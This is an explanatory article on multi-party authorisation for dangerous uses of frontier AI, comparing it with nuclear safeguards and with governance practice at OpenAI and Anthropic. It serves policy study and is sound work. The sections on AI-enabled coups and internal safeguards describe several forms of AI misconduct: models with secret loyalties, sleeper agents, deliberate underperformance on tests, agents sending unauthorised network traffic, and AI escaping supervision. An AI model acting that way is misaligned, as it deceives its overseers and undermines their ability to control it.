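# Multi-party authorisation for high-risk uses of frontier AI models

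## What multi-party authorisation is

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action may go ahead only after a set number of separate parties have approved it. Researchers have proposed it for the most dangerous uses of the most capable AI models, so that no company, official or executive could carry out such a use alone. Some AI companies require a second employee's consent for certain internal steps, and the US military has long applied related rules to nuclear weapons. Requiring an AI company to get outsiders' consent before it puts its own model to a dangerous use is still mostly a proposal.

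A power company might want to know how an attacker could break into the software running its grid. The public version of a leading model would refuse to write working attacks on such software, so the company might ask the model's developer to run a version without the refusals and share every exploitable flaw it finds. The request is reasonable because engineers need to know about the flaws to fix them, but an attacker could use the same list to cause a blackout.

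When the developer alone decides, a manager named in its own rules approves or refuses the request. The developer does not have to tell a regulator, and it could run the same search for its own purposes without any outside request. Under a 2-of-3 rule, there are three named approvers, such as the developer, a national cybersecurity agency and an independent safety institute, and the search starts only once two of them have agreed. The developer can approve it with either the agency or the institute. The agency and the institute can also approve it over the developer's objection, although a developer that holds the model might in practice still decline to run it.

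In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a larger version of this choice by itself when it judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the restraint but argued that it was no substitute for a governance scheme, because the next developer to build such a model may choose differently.

### Who controls the use of a model

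The power company has to ask because of how these models run. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, after which the developer can run many copies (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Training produces the model weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Running the trained model is called inference. A server loads the weights, takes in a request and computes an answer.

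Most users of frontier models have only hosted access, meaning that they send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner and get back the output but never the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes confining the most capable models to hosted access or similar agreements, with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access.

A request to a hosted model can be blocked at several points. The operator may reject the account, a filter may block the request or the answer, and the model is trained to refuse some requests. The filters described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are themselves language models, which at first blocked only help with biological weapons. An unrestricted, or helpful-only, model lacks the refusals and filters of the public version. Anthropic's arrangement for trusted customers removes only some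 of these restrictions. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from particular filters, and the company reserves the right to switch the filters back on.

Whoever runs the servers therefore chooses which version of the model to load, which filters to apply and whose account to close. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can set up their own servers. Anthropic guards the weights closely because a thief could run the model beyond the company's monitoring. The company's leadership already has the weights and the servers, and its staff can change the filters. An outside party that has a right to refuse but controls neither the weights nor the servers depends on the company's willingness to honour the refusal.

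### Authorisation, advice and audit

A company can involve outsiders in a decision in many ways and still make the decision itself. The easiest way to distinguish these from multi-party authorisation is to ask what happens when the outside party objects and what happens when it does nothing.

| Arrangement | Role of the outside party | If it objects | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Learns of the planned use | The use goes ahead | The use goes ahead |
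| Advice | Gives an opinion beforehand | The company may overrule it | The use goes ahead |
| Audit | Checks the company's conduct against a standard | The company gets an adverse finding | The use goes ahead |
| After-the-fact review | Examines a use that has already happened | The company may face consequences | Nothing changes |
| Stop power | Can order a halt | The use stops | The use goes ahead |
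| Authorisation | Gives or withholds consent beforehand | The use waits for enough other approvals | The use waits for enough other approvals |

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that control requires someone who can prevent or interrupt an action in time to change the outcome, and that the ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend falls short of this. The independent evaluators whom AI companies have begun to admit do not meet this standard, because they can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop an action.

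Their own remedy is a supervisor with the power to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. This is much stronger than an audit, but it still differs from authorisation in the last column of the table. If the supervisor is overworked or has not been told about an action, the action goes ahead, whereas under authorisation it would be delayed.

Government testing in the United States has so far been closer to advice than authorisation. Developers can submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 think-tank paper, points out that they can withdraw at any time. In a 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed a firmer system in which developers would test their models, publish the findings and answer to an agency with authority to act on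 them. This would amount to authorisation if the agency had to clear a model before release, but not if it could only order changes afterwards.

Timing matters most where the harm is hard to undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, in May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. A two-month delay may be tolerable when the purpose is to learn from an incident, but an audit that late would be useless for the power grid, where the list of flaws could have leaked on the first day. Audits are still useful under authorisation because approvers need evidence to judge requests.

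### Vetoes, quorums and separate institutions

A veto is one approver's power to stop an action by refusing. A quorum, written k-of-n, requires at least k of n named approvers to agree. Nobody has a veto under the 2-of-3 rule for the grid search, because if one approver refuses, the other two can still approve it. A 3-of-3 rule would give all three a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues give rocket launches as an example of everyone having a veto. Each station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

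A veto spreads power, because no single actor can go ahead with something that endangers everyone else. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it also concentrates power in each holder, who can block a development that all the others want.

A system can require several approvers without requiring them to be independent of each other. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* used the phrase "multi-party authorization" for an arrangement among colleagues, in which no employee has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason and get permission for a limited time. By 2025 the company had such a system for its model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and needs a second person's approval on the spot. The permission then expires automatically.

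This is dual control in practice, and it makes it harder to steal the weights by hijacking one account. Its standard weakness is collusion. The US standards agency NIST, whose text appears in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always approve each other's requests. Rotation doesn't help when the company itself makes the decision, because every possible pair answers to the same management, which can order them to approve or can rewrite the rule. Approvers in separate institutions have different employers and legal duties, and no single chief executive can instruct them all.

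### The nuclear precedents

Sastry and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for shared control of AI. The two relevant American safeguards, the two-person rule and the permissive action link, serve different purposes.

The two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. A Department of Energy order requires at least two authorised people to be present during every operation that gives access to a nuclear explosive. Each must know the work well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step, and must be in a position to detect it. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes how missile silo equipment enforced the rule by requiring the crew to turn two keys at nearly the same moment, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars people cleared to know how to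 bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team with access to one, an exclusion that designers of AI schemes might note.

The rule prevents sabotage by one insider and catches honest mistakes, but only because the second person understands what the first is doing. An approver who could not tell a dangerous search of the grid's software from a harmless one would not meet the nuclear standard, however independent they were.

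A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on the weapon. Without the code the arming circuits do not work, so soldiers can have custody of a weapon that they are unable to use. President Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, in American and allied hands alike, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty:

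- to guard against a single psychotic individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- to make the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner expected the locks then available to be "probably decisive" against a lone psychotic and to deter unauthorised use by troops. Full protection against seizure would need weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed.

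A PAL does not in itself require several people to agree. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, and that if the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. Some early locks did take a code split between two custodians, but that was a decision about who should know the code. Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as systems that need multiple authorised individuals, which is looser than the military's definition. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a PAL as a device that needs a coded input, delays deliberate unauthorised acts and makes authorised use easier. That definition claims only delay, and the department's 2013 directive similarly defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance.

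The 1996 manual also describes the closest nuclear parallel to having approvers in separate institutions. For American weapons assigned to allied forces, NATO commanders send authority to the allied unit that would deliver the weapon, while American commanders send it to the American unit that has custody. The American unit hands over the weapon only after a valid order has come through both chains of command.

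Neither safeguard stops an order from the proper authority, and in the United States that authority is one person. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the President can consult military leaders but needs no one's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the President's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are bound to follow only legal orders, but the Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces the President's sole authority to a 1948 policy paper. This authority gained a practical reason during the Cold War, because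 a President facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide.

The two officers with keys in an American missile silo carry out a nuclear strike that the president alone has authorised. The same safeguards at an AI company would stop a rogue engineer from using an unrestricted model variant to attack the power grid, but they would not stop the chief executive if he or she could authorise the attack alone. Multi-party authorisation goes further than the American nuclear system because it divides that final authority.

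### How the idea reached AI

The idea entered AI research piecemeal. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed dividing a model's weights among several parties so that they could run it only together. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, named "shareable execution control" as a research direction; the simplest case is a computer that needs several users' passwords. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically, but called this speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published a few months later, still listed shared control of models as an unsolved problem and called for proofs of concept.

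## The risks of leaving control with one party

Shared control takes time and can delay useful work, so it is worth having only if one party acting alone could do grave harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

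Their argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyberattack and political strategy. In April 2025, they considered such AI far beyond the systems of the day. But the argument starts from an observation about how people have taken power in the past.

### The many hands

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Attempts are rare in mature democracies, and Forethought attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. A general who plans a coup has to recruit officers, the officers have to bring their troops, and any of them can refuse or report the plan. Afterwards the new ruler still needs civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and they could stop cooperating.

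Illegitimate power grabs have always needed the cooperation of many people. AI labour would remove this check, because a leader whose soldiers and officials are machines does not have to persuade anyone. Anthropic makes the same argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how it wants the model to behave. It asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such power grabs require, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. A hard constraint prohibits helping with the most severe and flagrant attempts, so Claude should refuse however good the argument for helping seems. In less clear cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy for itself by considering whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful to account and whether they are acting openly.

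The history supports the premise, but it doesn't show that the check was ever very strong. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A model's refusal is also a weaker check than the refusals of many people. Soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, but copies of one model given the same instructions will mostly make the same decision, so a pretext that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The company can also rewrite the text. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the name "constitution" on the grounds that a political constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document doesn't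 set out to do.

Multi-party authorisation would let people refuse again, because the AI system would need their consent before it starts work. But only two or three people would have that power, where thousands once did. How much protection they give depends on which actions need their consent and whether they can tell what they are approving. Forethought describes three ways AI could help someone seize power, and an approval rule would work much better against some than others.

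### AI workforces loyal to one leader

An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey whoever runs it. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people will want AI systems in government and the military to follow the law. But it expects leaders to push for systems that obey them instead, and describes how choices that sound reasonable at the time could together give a leader personal control. A company might train its AI engineers to carry out any legal instruction because management thinks ethical limits would slow the work. An army facing a dangerous rival might rush to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and some of those robots would then carry out an illegal order.

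Multi-party authorisation could prevent a president acting alone from sending autonomous weapons against the legislature. Forethought suggests that large groups of these weapons should act on an order only after several senior officials have approved it, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

In civilian government, requiring multi-party authorisation would only slow a leader down. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers for wider surveillance or to enforce the law selectively against opponents. Each tax audit or prosecution would look routine, and no list of high-risk uses could sensibly include them all. The list could include the decision to install the AI workforce, but a popular leader might well get that approved. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the courts allow such a deployment under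 pressure from the head of state. Approvers who owed their jobs to that leader would be under even more pressure.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while it works for someone else. In the scenario that worries Forethought most, a chief executive has already replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive can then order these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model without any other person knowing. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually the armed forces buy systems that secretly obey the executive.

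Only a small part of this chain has been observed, and the rest is forecast. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models, which hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Forethought judged in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

Multi-party authorisation would mostly fail to catch a secretly loyal model, because approvers decide on requests, and the requests involving such a model would look ordinary. A company might ask to train its next model, or to supply the army with a model that has passed its tests. Those tests might find nothing, because a secretly loyal model could underperform on purpose and the testers might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

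The rule would have to cover training itself to have a chance of catching the loyalty as it was introduced. Forethought suggests that several people review all the code used in development, and that models refuse to help with research that could serve either purpose until several people have signed off. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty introduced during training.

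### Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities

Multi-party authorisation is best suited to the problem of exclusive access. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use helpful-only models, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects fewer people to have access as models become more dangerous, though those at the top would keep it. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version for productivity, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Once AI did the research, the company might no longer employ the people who would have noticed this kind of access.

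If armies had come to rely on autonomous weapons, someone in that position could hack many of them at once, disabling some and commanding the others. This is more plausible if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, because they might share the same flaws. An executive with automated factories could secretly build a private drone force. A politician might not need force, and could instead use the model to win elections by large margins and find loopholes in the constitutional limits on the office.

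Requiring outside consent to run the unrestricted variant would block all of these at the first step, as long as the requirement also applied to the chief executive and the approvers controlled something the executive could not do without. Forethought recommends multi-party permissions for such models, among other security measures, and says these measures have to withstand the most senior insiders.

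The block would still have gaps. Technical staff routinely fine-tune models (train them a little further for some purpose), and any fine-tuning could produce a variant that ignores the original restrictions. A lock on the stored copy would not cover that variant. Conspirators can also authorise their own request if they include enough approvers to make up the quorum. Under the 2-of-3 rule for the grid search, the developer's chief executive would need to win over only one of the other two approvers.

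Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it offers two replies. First, a contract or a law involves other parties, who can resist a change. Second, many people who would seize power if they happened to have the means would not work for years to acquire them. The second reply is a guess about motives, unsupported by data. If it is right, an approval rule could be useful even if a determined plotter could eventually get round it, because it would keep the opportunity from arising by accident.

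### Power that builds up unseen

Outsiders can't object to something that happens entirely inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examines this problem in internal deployment, a company's use of its own models within the company. In one scenario, a company uses its best model for AI research, the model helps build a better one, and the cycle repeats. As it does, a person or group within the company, or the company as a whole, gains enormous power before anyone outside notices.

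They give a rough calculation of the speed. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance to a third each year. Efficiency after *t* years is 3^*t* times its starting level. If the company's model raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the company makes an ordinary year's improvement when 9^*t* = 3, at *t* = 1/2, or six months. After a full year it has the efficiency that outsiders would expect after two. The factor of 9 is an assumption, so the calculation only illustrates what such an acceleration would mean.

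Because the gains come from software, the company would not have to order more chips or build another data centre, the signs that outsiders usually watch for. It could then staff itself largely with AI and build up more economic power than any company has had before. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, and note that the people involved might not intend it.

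An approval rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover a company that kept its best model to itself. The rule would also have to cover internal use, and approvers would need a way to find out about that use without relying solely on the company's word. Even then, it would be hard to tell when internal research became dangerous, because each round would look much like the one before.

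The explosion in capability and the hidden accumulation of power are both hypothetical. But companies were already known in 2025 to use their models internally for months before releasing them to the public. The following spring, Anthropic went further with Mythos, which it did not plan to release generally.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

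Anthropic's main reason was the model's skill at hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's view that AI models had surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. That is just short of the level Forethought had in mind, and in only one of the fields it listed, but only a year earlier Forethought had judged such abilities to be far beyond existing systems. Anthropic also expected the same capabilities to spread soon to developers who might be less careful, with severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, and it wanted the people who defend important software to have a head start.

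Evidence suggests that the head start was useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

Forethought had recommended much the same order a year earlier, with those who secure critical systems getting strong hacking capabilities first. It also recommended that several parties closely monitor the defensive work, because someone who finds a flaw can quietly exploit it instead of fixing it.

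The obvious criticism is that one private company decided, by its own criteria, which infrastructure mattered most and which organisations to trust. All nine companies on Fortune's list are American, and a foreign bank or government that was left out had no body to appeal to. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, makes a more hostile complaint about the industry as a whole, accusing a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology.

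The hostile reading is hard to reconcile with some of what Anthropic did. It gave the model to Google and Microsoft, its competitors in AI, and published a 244-page account of the model's capabilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time it had published such a document for a model it was not selling to the public. A company that wanted to build up power in secret would have done the opposite. The episode is therefore evidence that one company can hold and ration a capability of this kind, but not that anyone used it to gain power.

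A 2-of-3 approval rule might not have changed the list of partners much, since a cybersecurity agency would probably have agreed that Microsoft and Cisco should scan their code. It could have delayed the scans by some weeks, while flaws stayed unfixed. The larger difference is that the rule would also have limited Anthropic's own high-risk uses of the model, whereas Project Glasswing limited what outsiders could do with it.

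### The case for spreading capabilities

Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author whose family left a dictatorship in Egypt, fears concentrated power as much as Forethought does but draws a different conclusion. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI, and thinks this is the best way to let defenders secure their own systems. In Naam's view, competition between companies already lowers the risk of a monopoly, and openly published model weights lower it further. Naam would also like developers to use each other's AI systems to check one another. Naam's argument most relevant to multi-party authorisation is that the controls proposed against misuse are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism.

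In a July 2026 essay, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, with one extremely powerful AI built by whoever got there first, with a "Plural" one. Naam argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict access, because over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. Naam would reconsider if a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

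The historical argument is strong, but it is weaker for technologies that let a few people kill a great many, because governments never allowed those to spread freely. A reader replied to the July essay by asking what a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would look like. Naam's test also covers only what a model could do by itself, and a model that could not end humanity alone might still help a small group start a pandemic. Another critic, Dickens (2026), accepts most of the worry about power in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*. He expects superintelligent AI to end liberal democracy by default, and he sketches how it might be possible to spread control gradually. But he also thinks that the spread of AI makes catastrophe from competition more likely, and he would prefer to pause frontier development.

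Forethought takes a position in between on dangerous capabilities. The risk of a coup is very high if only one party holds such a capability, but if everyone has it, so do terrorists and hostile states. Sharing it among several trusted parties, such as auditors, safety institutes and different branches of government, keeps both risks lower. For most other capabilities, Forethought sides with Naam. It would make AI capabilities in political strategy and general intellectual work publicly available wherever possible, so that no leader has a better adviser than everyone else.

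Multi-party authorisation does not require a singleton, since several competing companies could each be subject to it for a short list of uses while the public kept access to everything else. Naam's warning applies more strongly to a scheme in which the same few approvers decide for every company, because whoever captured them would control the whole field. If anyone can download a model with the same capability, restricting the hosted version achieves very little. For hacking, much of the disagreement is about timing. Wide access helps defenders find flaws, but it also helps attackers until someone fixes them.

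### Whether other dangers come first

Power grabs may also be the wrong risk to plan for. Duncan is more worried about cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure. If outsiders are the main danger, the filters and identity checks that companies already run provide most of the protection, and extra approvers help mainly when someone asks for an exemption, as the power company did. Extra approvers could not stop a criminal from running a stolen or openly published model.

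Others consider the greatest risk to be loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can't stop them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. All of these are forecasts, and there is no record of past cases that could settle which risk is greatest.

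Forethought argues that the danger of a coup doesn't depend on whether developers solve the control problem. If they learn to make AI reliably obedient, one person could use it to seize power. If they fail without realising it, a plotter might seize power using AI systems that later take it for themselves. An approval rule is less useful against loss of control, because an AI system that has escaped supervision won't seek approval. The rule could still help earlier, by letting an outside party block a company's plan to give a model more autonomy.

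The two concerns conflict most sharply over speed. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development. If that proves impossible, Alexander wants the companies that take safety seriously to build as large a lead as they can and use it to research how to make AI safe before a careless rival catches up. Waiting for outside approvers could shorten that lead. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to a small group deciding that they are the good guys and racing ahead. Alexander's plan does need somebody to judge which companies are careful, and the companies are badly placed to do it. But if only the careful companies accepted an approval rule, only they would be delayed, so a scheme meant to limit every developer would probably have to be compulsory.

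## Comparing shared authorisation with a company's internal safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic require several people to agree before some dangerous steps are taken, but nearly all of those people are employees or directors of the company. These arrangements are internal safeguards, meaning rules, reviews and technical limits that a developer runs and can change. If they work well enough, requiring a second institution's approval would add little except delay.

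### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs the release of models with dangerous capabilities. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must stop work on the model until it has specified those safeguards.

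An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and a report on the safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without hearing from them. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". By the test applied earlier to outsiders, the group gives advice and the board has stop power, because a release needs only the chief executive's approval and goes ahead if the board does nothing.

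The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than the restructuring agreements intended. The group suspects the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to do more, but concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

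OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a quorum for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Under the proposal, a team should write a safety case before it continues a large run of this kind. A safety case, a term used by airlines and nuclear operators, is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence.

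*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, describes the steps that follow. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, and the board committee can read the file.

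This is real authorisation, because the run cannot start until every reviewer agrees. With three reviewers, that is a 3-of-3 rule, so a research head eager to start cannot outvote a worried head of safety. The review also happens early enough to matter for secret loyalties. But the reviewers are all colleagues who answer to the same chief executive, and OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects them to change.

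In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described required reviews at two later points, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before the company releases it. The review before staff use partly closes the gap left by rules that apply only to releases, but OpenAI still conducts it internally.

OpenAI can also rewrite its own rules. The advisory group makes a recommendation on any change to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive decides. One clause lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

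OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to meet Californian and European law, adds some public disclosure. Material changes to it go before the board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders would learn that OpenAI had weakened a rule, but the framework gives them no power to prevent it.

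### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) outlines its steps. The policy sets capability thresholds, and the company writes risk reports that assess its models against them. Executives give their approval, and outsiders sometimes review the risk too. The company then decides whether to tighten its safeguards and whether to release the model.

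Anthropic's two-party authorisation for access to the model weights covers a much narrower decision. OpenAI similarly lists "multi-party approval" among its controls on unreleased weights. These rules do little to stop a chief executive from misusing a model, because the executive can tell staff to run it on the company's own servers, where the weights already are.

At both companies, rules requiring several people to agree constrain staff more tightly than they constrain the company's leader. OpenAI's training vetoes are a partial exception, as long as the chief executive respects them.

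### The outsiders now inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same month.

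Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators could examine this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

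The first results came within three weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose the removal and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

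METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Whether or not the review influenced the filing, Anthropic decided when the threshold applied, and METR could only publish its doubts.

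Four organisations signed up in November for narrower assignments at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
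| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It also sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn nothing from this pilot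 about the kind of model that causes most concern in scenarios of hidden power.

Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable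 to an employee's.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

AI companies do not need approval from any of these organisations. If METR concluded that an OpenAI training run was dangerous, the run would continue until OpenAI decided to stop it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) takes this criticism furthest, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts that the rules for accountants would allow the social ties that METR has disclosed between its staff and AI company employees. The point about authority is correct, but the suspicion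 that METR would be too friendly to criticise Anthropic looks weaker since METR published its disagreement over the July models.

Under the Transluce agreement, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full, unredacted report. This could give the outsider's findings more force, because the committee is the only group at OpenAI that can take a decision away from the chief executive. It is unknown whether the committee would use that power.

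### Pauses and dismissals

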